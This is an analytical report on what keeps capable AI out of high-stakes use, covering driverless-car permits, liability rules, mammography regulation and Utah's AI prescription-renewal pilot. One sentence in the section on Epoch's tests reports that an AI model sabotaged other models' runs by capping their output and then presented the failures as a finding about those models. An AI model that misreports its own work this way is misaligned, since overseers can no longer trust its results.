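# Societal, legal, economic and military constraints on deploying human-level AI in high-stakes settings

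## What can keep a capable AI system out of use

AI systems now do some professional tasks about as well as professionals do, yet many of these systems stay out of use. A hospital may own software that reads an X-ray correctly and still pay a doctor to read it. Sometimes this is because the software handles unusual cases poorly, but often the reason is outside the software. A regulation may require a doctor's signature, an insurer may refuse to cover the risk, a union contract may prohibit the system, or the decision may be one that a judge has to make.

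These outside reasons weigh most in high-stakes settings, where a single error can kill, imprison or ruin someone, or cannot be undone. They take effect at deployment, when a system's outputs start to have real consequences, so a laboratory can build and test a system for years without meeting any of them.

### Human-level, one task at a time

Human-level AI performs a given task about as well as a competent professional. The term applies to one task at a time because the same system can be excellent at one job and poor at a closely related one. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) found that physicians' leading diagnosis agreed with the reference in 57% of 150 primary-care cases. Four frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) scored between 67% and 79%, but reviewers graded them separately from the physicians,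 so the comparison is loose. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), models from three of the same families all missed a fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone near the thumb, on a wrist X-ray. A specialist radiology model identified the fracture correctly. The specialist model's maker published this example, so it illustrates unevenness but is weak evidence of average skill.

By late 2026, the best general models had reached expert level on many computer tasks. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes a business plan from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that would have impressed him coming from a team of his MBA students. The same model built a literature course that was accurate but joyless, and it did not identify the joylessness until he complained. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models work from its own staff and graded the results as it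 would an employee's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met that standard in November. The six included Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earlier versions of the same two models, led an October round of the test with an average of 65% each. A score is the share of grading criteria a piece of work meets, and only 100% would justify handing the task over. A manager would reject or revise work that scored 65%. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a finding about those models. The exception was making a basic chart. Fable 5.1's first try was acceptable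 most of the time, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. This required no change to laws or contracts, which is roughly what one would expect where a bad chart wastes a few minutes.

### Telling a technical failure from a non-technical constraint

A barrier to deployment is a non-technical constraint if it would remain even with a system that did the task as well as a competent professional. Otherwise, the problem is a technical failure, and better engineering can solve it.

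One example of a technical obstacle comes from *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark by Surge AI, a company that sells AI training data. A client asked an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax exclusion worth up to $250,000, but it didn't mention that she would lose the exclusion if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. A good accountant would have told her, and an agent that did the same would not face this obstacle.

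Even if software read mammograms as well as a good radiologist, a US clinic would still need a doctor to interpret the images. The federal regulations in eCFR's *Quality standards* require the interpreting physician to hold a state license to practice medicine, and the written report must include that physician's name. The physician must also have 60 hours of education in mammography and read at least 960 examinations every 24 months. Although software could read that many in an afternoon, no improvement in accuracy would give it a medical license, so the barrier meets the test for a non-technical constraint.

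The same regulation also requires any device used in mammography to first meet the applicable authorization requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. This requirement also applies to good and bad devices alike, but a maker can meet it with evidence, which is not true of the license requirement.

Technical and non-technical constraints are seldom easy to separate in real disputes. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained a CE mark, the certification a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. Vara writes that the obstacle had "little to do with the performance of the algorithms" and instead cites accuracy that drifts when the software meets new hardware or a different population, and the human oversight that the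 EU's AI Act requires. The oversight requirement is a non-technical constraint, but the drift looks like a technical failure despite Vara's description, since a radiologist who got worse with each new scanner would not count as competent.

The software also may not have reached the standard. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that the main study behind the certificate covered 463,094 women but tested radiologists reading with AI support rather than AI reading alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work from 2015 to 2025, puts the average accuracy of such software at about 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with an expected range of 0.73 to 0.96 in a new screening program. The review concludes that researchers have not yet produced the evidence for replacing the radiologist.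 A screening program that declines the software today may therefore be responding to a real gap in the evidence. It will not be clear whether the program also had other reasons until researchers close that gap.

### Legal, economic, political and military constraints

Legal constraints forbid a use of AI or reserve a decision for a person. By the end of 2025, 21 US states had enacted 33 laws on AI in healthcare, according to Dickinson Wright's *The State of AI Regulation in Healthcare*, and several of these states require a licensed clinician to make the final decision. Older laws can have the same effect without mentioning AI. Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025) reports that some regulators think software that decides whether a treatment is medically necessary could be practicing medicine without a license. Legislatures can also remove these barriers. The Cicero Institute's *AI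 Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a think tank's draft for state lawmakers, would create a licensing route for autonomous medical AI.

An economic constraint applies when a use is lawful but the firm that would deploy the system, its insurer or its lender expects to lose money on it after accounting for the cost of possible accidents. A lack of insurance may keep a lawful product out of use as effectively as a ban.

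Political constraints come from people who can put enough pressure on those in charge to stop a deployment: workers who can strike, voters, and the officials who depend on them. They object on grounds that include jobs, fairness and plain distrust. Critics often suspect that the real motive is self-interest. The Cicero Institute's bill, for instance, contains a finding that regulations must not protect the economic interests of "human incumbents". The critics may be right in a given case, but a rule can protect both doctors' incomes and patients' safety, so evidence that it protects incomes does not disprove the safety benefit.

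Private lawsuits and insurance constrain military use much less than civilian use, because the harm may be deliberate and the user is a state. The limits come from the laws of war, military orders, treaties and the contracts under which armed forces buy software. Many of the arguments concern whether to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each consequential action before it takes effect. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A system can also stay out of use because a commander declines it or a company refuses to supply it.

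### Before use or after harm

A society can intervene before a product is used or after it causes harm. Under prior approval, nobody may use the product until an authority or a set procedure has cleared it, and the maker must show that it is safe enough. Under liability, anyone may deploy the product, and the legal duty to pay arises only after it has hurt someone. Mammography software in the United States is subject to both. The FDA must clear it before use, and if it harms a patient, the case can go to court.

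Prior approval can prevent accidents, but it depends on what the regulator can learn from tests, and patients who would have benefited from a good product go without it during the review. Regulators can shorten the wait for some products. In November 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough device designation to software that drafts radiology reports, as its maker announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation speeds up the review but does not itself permit sale.

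Liability uses information about what went wrong in actual use, which no test provides, and it leaves the decision to deploy with the firm that knows the product best. But it deters only a party that can be made to pay. A start-up with $2 million in assets can lose no more from a $2 billion accident than from a $2 million one. Lawyers call a firm that cannot cover the damages it owes judgment-proof. Money also repairs some injuries much better than others, and advocates of checking systems before deployment begin their case with this point.

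Supervision during use comes between the two moments. Vara's certificate depends on a monitoring system that returns a clinic to full radiologist reading when the clinic's cancer-detection or recall rates move outside set limits. A regulator that attaches such a condition to an approval keeps some power to refuse the product after it is on the market.

### One missed cancer under three liability rules

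Suppose a clinic lets software clear normal mammograms by itself. After the clinic installs a new X-ray machine, the software reads the unfamiliar images slightly less accurately and clears a mammogram on which a tumor is visible. Doctors find the cancer eighteen months later, when it is harder to treat. Every liability rule requires the patient to show that the delay harmed her, but the rules differ in what else she must show.

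Negligence is liability for harm caused by taking less care than a reasonable person or firm would. The clinic is liable to the patient if it didn't recheck the software on the new machine and a careful clinic would have. If the clinic made every sensible check, she bears the loss herself unless someone else was careless.

A product liability claim is made against the maker or seller and depends on whether the product was defective. A patient whose cancer was missed by an AI system reading her mammogram might argue that a safer design would have flagged unfamiliar images, or that the manual should have warned about new machines. The miss alone would not prove a defect, because all readers of mammograms, human or not, miss some cancers.

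Under strict liability, a party must pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. If the law made a clinic strictly liable for its software, the clinic would have to pay for harm the software caused, no matter how many checks it had made. US courts apply this rule to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, but ordinary medical care falls under negligence.

The choice of liability rule can decide whether a human-level system gets used. Suppose the software saves a clinic $30 per mammogram but causes one harmful miss in every 10,000, at an average of $500,000 each, for an expected loss of $50 per mammogram. Under negligence, a careful clinic pays none of that loss and gains $30. Under strict liability, it loses $20 on every reading and goes back to the radiologist, who makes the same number of mistakes but is liable only for careless ones. The best argument for strict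 liability is that patients bear the $50 loss under negligence. Strict liability also gives clinics an incentive to push errors below the level that reasonable care would reach.

US malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI, according to AJMC's guide to AI in radiology (2026). Mezrich, a physician quoted in Health Imaging, says the law treats decision-support software as the radiologist's instrument, so the radiologist is responsible for its mistakes. Radiologists also take a risk when they overrule the software, because jurors may judge them more harshly if the AI had correctly found a cancer (AJMC, 2026). If no radiologist is involved, as Vara's certificate allows for normal mammograms, the patient has to hold the clinic or the manufacturer responsible instead.

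### Accuracy and the right to decide

People sometimes refuse to use a capable AI system for reasons that have little to do with accidents. One reason is that the system may lack legitimacy, the accepted right of a person or body to make a decision that binds others. Legitimacy depends on who makes the decision and by what procedure, rather than on whether the decision is correct. For example, a forecaster who predicted every election perfectly would still have no right to appoint the winners. Legitimacy usually comes from things like appointment under law, a duty to give reasons, and the possibility of appeal or removal.

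Reading a mammogram is mostly a matter of accuracy, so a patient has reason to want software that does it better. Sentencing a defendant also requires authority, because people disagree about what the correct sentence is and the defendant must submit to the answer anyway. Software that reproduced a judge's sentences exactly would still hold no judicial office. Accuracy does affect authority, because a court that regularly convicted innocent people would lose its standing. A legislature could also give software formal authority over some decisions, and greater accuracy might persuade it to do so.

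### Nine cases, four questions

The cases that follow run from 2016 to December 2026 and come from nine areas: driverless cars, medicine, damage by AI agents, insurance, decisions by the state, ports, a supplier's dispute with the Pentagon, weapons, and the release of frontier models. In each case, a machine could do the work, or someone with a stake in it seriously claimed that it could, and an identifiable person or body had the power to refuse. The cases cover all four kinds of constraint and both moments of intervention. Because they were selected for visible conflict, they cannot be used to estimate how often capable systems enter use without resistance.

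For each case, the relevant questions are who can refuse the AI system, on what grounds, at what point, and what evidence would change the decision. The FDA can block the sale of an AI mammogram reader on safety grounds. A European screening program can decline to adopt one, and some national guidelines already rule out AI that reads mammograms alone. Trials could change both decisions, especially by counting deaths and the cancers that surface between screening rounds, data that the review of the past decade lists as still missing. The US also requires a licensed physician for every reading, and trial results could at most lead the government to rewrite that requirement.

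## Driverless cars in California

California has let companies test self-driving cars on public roads since 2014, and with nobody at the wheel since 2018. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now carries paying passengers there in driverless cars. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, did the same until October 2023, when the state suspended its permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In November 2026 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, although they have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

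### Three permits and two regulators

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which also licenses human drivers, decides whether a driverless car may use the state's roads. A company first tests with a safety driver in the car, then tests without one, and then applies for deployment. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a company testing ordinary-sized cars must cover 50,000 miles in each test phase, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This is an example of staged deployment, in which each expansion of a system's use depends on its record in the previous stage.

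The average American takes about four years to drive 50,000 miles and usually injures nobody, so the mileage alone is weak evidence of safety. The company must therefore also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one stated use. Lawyers at Covington count at least 14 safety areas that the argument must address, according to the firm's blog, Inside Global Tech. They also note that the DMV must find no "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury, a term the regulations don't define.

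Each permit covers an operational design domain, the roads and conditions for which the company designed the car. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires the company to show that it can pay court judgments through insurance, a bond or its own funds. State law sets the amount at $5 million, which reduces but does not eliminate the risk that a company will be unable to pay what a court orders.

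The California Public Utilities Commission regulates paid rides in driverless cars. A company with a DMV permit cannot charge fares until the commission approves its passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how riders identify the right car and reach a person for help. In August 2026, commission staff approved Waymo's expansion into more of the state, almost nine months after the DMV had done so. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolleys, that robotaxis would hurt the taxi trade and that cities should have a say. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that staff set the protest aside without ruling on its merits because road safety was the DMV's responsibility and the other complaints concerned policy that staff had no authority to reopen. Cities therefore cannot veto robotaxis through this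 procedure.

The California DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before it restricts a deployment permit, but it can act the same day if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. The department's director, or an employee the director appoints, presides over the hearing.

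### The suspension of Cruise

In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise to run a commercial service around the clock in San Francisco. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews and stalled at intersections, and one had collided with a fire truck. The DMV's only formal sanction at the time was to suspend or revoke a permit, so it negotiated with Cruise, which agreed to halve its fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

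On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Its software had wrongly classified the impact as a collision from the side, after which pulling over is often sensible. The Cruise car may have been unable to avoid hitting her, but Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

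Cruise met regulators the next day. The DMV said Cruise showed it a video that ended at the first stop. It said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage ten days later. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had tried to play the whole video at meetings with officials, but that internet problems had interfered at some of them. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

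The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on October 24, 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.42*, the state's rule on testing permits at the time, required the department to suspend a permit immediately when necessary for public safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension and never regained its California permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

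Press reports put Cruise's settlement with the pedestrian at between $8 million and $12 million, and its known fines came to about $2 million. Both are small compared with what General Motors had invested. Losing permission to operate hurt Cruise far more than the damages did, though the suspension was only one reason for the closure. General Motors also cited growing competition and the cost of expanding.

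It is hard to tell how much the concealment mattered, because the dragging alone might have justified a suspension. The DMV had treated one earlier crash more mildly. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign, and the DMV pulled the company's permit. According to the California State Assembly, federal investigators found that Pony.ai had promptly fixed the software error, and by late 2022 the DMV had let it test again with a safety driver. The comparison is rough because that crash did not involve a pedestrian.

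### The freeway order against Waymo

Waymo began selling freeway rides in Los Angeles in November 2025. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove into construction zones 13 times in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026. The company stopped freeway rides, recalled the software and returned to freeways in late July after an update.

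The update did not solve the problem. On November 5 three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes a widely shared video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to force it to slow down.

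On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Similar incidents on May 18 were followed by restrictions and corrective actions, but new incidents still occurred, a DMV spokesman told KQED for *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026).

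Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries, and it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It still suspended freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. The company plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their permitted domain. As of November 18, the DMV had given no date for a decision.

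The DMV's reason for the order was a technical failure in one part of the driving task, since a professional driver who repeatedly drove into closed work zones would not count as competent. The law let the department act on that failure before anyone got hurt. The April 2026 rules also let it restrict particular roads, hours and fleet sizes, so Waymo kept its service on ordinary streets. That service provides more than half a million trips a week across all of Waymo's cities. Under the earlier rules that applied to Cruise, the DMV's only choices would have been a voluntary deal or a full suspension.

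### What 271 million miles can show

In September 2026 Waymo published a safety analysis of 271 million driverless miles. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and that the gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo puts the reduction at 82%, which together with the 841 figure implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, so any serious doubt must be about whether the comparison with human drivers is sound.

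Kusano and colleagues at Waymo set out the method in a 2025 paper on the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles. They counted every crash with a reported injury, regardless of fault, and divided by the miles driven. For the human rate, they used police crash records from the same cities and adjusted for the parts of town where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human figure to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police. This adjustment is reasonable because Waymo must report crashes that many human drivers would not, but the size of the reduction depends partly on it.

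An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, the rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) indicates that Austin was an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

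The human average also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Beating that average is good for public health, but it is easier than matching a sober professional driver in a modern car. Waymo's cars may well match such a driver on city streets, though an 82% reduction relative to the average does not prove it.

Deaths are much harder to measure than injuries because they are so rare. Kalra and Paddock worked out how much driving it would take to measure them in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organization RAND. Americans then suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a driverless fleet were exactly that dangerous. The probability that it would drive n miles without a death is e^(−rn), where r is the death rate per mile, or 0.0000000109. To be 95% confident that the fleet is safer than this, one needs a distance over which so dangerous a fleet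 would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = ln(20) ÷ r = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years in the easiest case. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, that its death rate is 20% lower than the human rate.

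Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million in RAND's calculation, but that figure applies only if nobody dies. The California State Assembly counts two deaths, regardless of fault, in all the crashes that self-driving car companies have reported to NHTSA since 2021. If both crashes involved Waymo, the same method would require about 578 million miles. Human drivers at the fatality rate RAND used would average about three deaths over 271 million miles, and would have two or fewer about 43% of the time by chance.

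The calculation also assumes that the death rate stays constant, but Waymo keeps changing its software and driving on new kinds of road. The company's mileage is therefore strong evidence that its cars cause fewer injuries on the streets where they have mostly driven, but weak evidence about deaths and even weaker evidence about freeway construction zones.

### The cost of waiting for better cars

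If nobody can prove a low death rate before deployment, a regulator that insists on proof will wait a very long time. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), also for RAND, Kalra and Groves estimated how such a wait would affect road deaths. They compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early deployment saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios over about 15 years, and in all of them over 30 years. In some scenarios, the difference reached hundreds of thousands of lives.

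About 40,000 people die on US roads each year. As a simplified example, suppose driverless cars took over a tenth of all driving and were 10% safer than human drivers. They would save 400 lives a year, or 4,000 over ten years. If they then became 75% safer than human drivers, they would save 3,000 lives a year. Waiting for the safer cars would mean 4,000 more deaths in the first ten years and no fewer deaths afterwards. This result depends on the safer cars arriving on the same date either way.

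If crashes in the early years caused a public backlash that delayed better driverless cars by more than 16 months, early deployment would cause more deaths than it prevented. On the other hand, driving on real roads probably speeds up improvement, which would strengthen the case for starting early. The Cruise episode is modest evidence against a lasting backlash. On January 11, 2024, less than three months after suspending Cruise, the California DMV approved the expansion of Waymo, Cruise's rival, into Los Angeles.

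A more serious difficulty is that Kalra and Groves's permissive policy assumes regulators know the cars are 10% safer. The arithmetic in *Driving to Safety* implies that they could not know this about deaths before deployment. They would have to rely on injury crashes, simulations and the company's word, and Cruise's conduct showed how unreliable a company's word can be. Staged deployment is a sensible response because it gains some of the benefit of starting early while limiting the damage if the estimate is wrong.

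The argument about waiting for near-perfect cars applies only weakly to the Waymo order. The DMV asked Waymo to fix a known fault that had recurred after one attempted repair, and it let the rest of the service keep running.

### Who answers for a crash

Requiring permission to operate is one way to hold a company responsible, and making it pay after a crash is another. A driverless taxi has no driver to blame. Driver-assistance systems steer and brake while a person supervises, so the blame can be split between that person and the company.

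In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami split the blame for a 2019 crash between Tesla and the driver, George McGee. McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and had not warned them adequately.

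The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, which left Tesla with an appeal to the federal court of appeals in Atlanta. The verdict came six years after the crash and depended on details of one driver's behavior that may not apply to later cases.

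Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle responsibility in advance by making a company legally responsible for how each vehicle that the government authorizes as self-driving drives. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving while the system is in control. Under a 2018 law, the vehicle's insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, so an injured person does not have to prove a software defect. The main scheme of the 2024 Act is due to take effect in the second half of 2027, and courts have yet to test it.

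The British Act also sets a clearer standard than California's "unreasonable risk". Its safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a comparison that excludes the drunk and distracted drivers in Waymo's benchmark. The Act makes it a crime to give the government false safety information about a self-driving vehicle or to withhold safety information, as Cruise did in the United States.

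Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice goes to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV. It carries no specified penalty, so running a red light costs a driverless car's owner less than it would cost a human driver, unless the DMV takes action against the manufacturer's permit.

### Why a better average may not be enough

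Driverless cars can be safer than human drivers on average but more dangerous in a rare situation. Suppose that one in every thousand of Waymo's miles passed through freeway work zones, and that its cars had ten times as many injury crashes there as human drivers. If people crashed at their usual rate in those zones, this would add about ten crashes to Waymo's 185. The overall reduction would fall only from 82% to about 81%, but road workers would face ten times the usual danger. The work-zone figures are invented, but they show why the DMV could accept Waymo's statistics in full and still close the freeways to its cars.

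Waymo's cars also share their software, so many of them can make the same mistake at once. Human drivers make more mistakes overall, but they rarely all make the same one at the same time. Three Waymo cars entered the same closure on Route 101. When a power cut disabled San Francisco's traffic signals in December 2025, the company's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and one call from emergency dispatchers was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly.

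Permission to operate driverless cars also depends on the public, which did not choose to share the road with them. In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, 81% of Americans said they were concerned about driverless cars, and 61% of all respondents said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. Drivers' unions object mainly because of jobs, so better safety figures would not resolve their objection. The wider public may accept driverless cars more readily if a regulator visibly enforces its rules.

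The case against the freeway order is that nobody was hurt and that human drivers also crash in work zones, where roughly 900 people die each year in the United States. The DMV justified the order by citing repeated incursions into closed lanes, but gave no rate per mile or comparison with human drivers. If former Waymo passengers now take the same freeways with human drivers, some may be in more danger than before. The order was still a reasonable precaution after a failed repair, but whether it should last depends on how often Waymo's updated cars enter closed lanes per freeway mile compared with human drivers. Waymo can measure its own rate during supervised tests.

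## AI that diagnoses and prescribes

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The start-up Doctronic runs the system, which handles only drugs that a doctor has already prescribed to the patient. Utah plans for the system eventually to send renewals to pharmacies without a doctor approving each one. Seven months into the pilot, doctors were still approving every renewal first, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

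Three kinds of rules can keep medical AI from American patients. The FDA clears medical devices, the states license doctors, and Medicare and private insurers decide which services to pay for. Utah suspended some of its own licensing rules for Doctronic, but the state has no power over the FDA or what insurers cover.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. Together with the agency that regulates a field, the office can suspend a state rule for one company for a year, and it can extend that period. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets the terms for Doctronic. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to treat the AI's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice,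 and not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on them. Patients keep their right to sue, and the office can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

A patient who wants a renewal proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed. The patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in her health. If her answers fit the system's guidelines, it approves a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to change a dose or start a new drug.

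The list of about 190 drugs includes atorvastatin for cholesterol, albuterol for asthma, sertraline for depression and several birth control pills. It excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics, and controlled substances such as opioids. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes the list as also excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it proposes that patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, both on the list, have current laboratory results on file before a renewal. The office has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

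Like California's permits for driverless cars, the agreement sets up a staged deployment. Doctors were to check the first 250 patients' renewals before they went to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. From then on, doctors would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later tightened the early stage and now requires 250 supervised prescriptions for each group of drugs, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

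Even a perfect record over 250 prescriptions would leave room for a fairly high rate of dangerous errors. If the system made such an error in 1.2% of renewals, its chance of getting through 250 without one would be about 5%:

(1 − 0.012)^250 ≈ 0.05

After 1,250 renewals without an error, the same method could rule out only error rates above about 0.24%, or one renewal in 400. The later monthly samples therefore matter a good deal, because most rare errors will appear after doctors stop checking every case.

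### The first five months

The state published its first results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. The AI sent the other 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered the referral too cautious in 31% of them.

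Out of 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72. The first doctor hesitated over six or seven of these, and about two got neither doctor's approval. About nine other patients waited for a doctor who thought the wait was unnecessary.

The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so they might never learn of a symptom it failed to ask about. An independent review has begun. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledges that there was no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought these were unlikely to harm typical users.

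It is unclear how much agreement between an AI and its reviewers a regulator should demand. Legion Health, which runs a second Utah pilot for psychiatric drugs, needs agreement above 98% on its first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fail that test if the state counted agreement the same way. However, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that Doctronic's reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. A 98% threshold may therefore require more agreement than doctors reach with each other, unless the cases are very simple. Agreement is also only a proxy for patients' health, which the early data do not measure.

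### The medical board's objection

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because otherwise people can stay on the wrong dose or an outdated drug for years.

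The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that doctors were reviewing every renewal and that the board's role is advisory. This is a good answer for the supervised stage, but it does not address the board's main concern, which is what happens once a doctor no longer reviews each renewal. The board later ratified its letter unanimously and now has a working group that meets with the office.

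Critics of the pilot also want the AI to have access to the patient's full medical record. A dispensing history does not show that a patient's kidneys are failing, or that a hospital doctor wrote a note telling the patient to stop a drug. In its memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recommended encouraging patients to share their records but not requiring it, because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a requirement could exclude many of them. The office also noted that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based on a dispensing record. It conceded that the comparison is imperfect, because old records are most useful for long-term illness and pharmacists usually see the patient in person.

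Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that most of the drugs were low risk. She worries more about what follows a successful trial because, she said, one approved use of AI in healthcare quickly leads to many others. Utah has since let an AI from Nolla Health diagnose mild acne and recommend creams for it, with two doctors approving each prescription at first. The office has about 40 more proposals to evaluate. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

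### What the FDA regulates

Federal law defines a medical device largely by its purpose, so software meant to diagnose or treat disease can be a device even though it has no physical parts. Most makers of AI devices get clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which often requires no clinical trial. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

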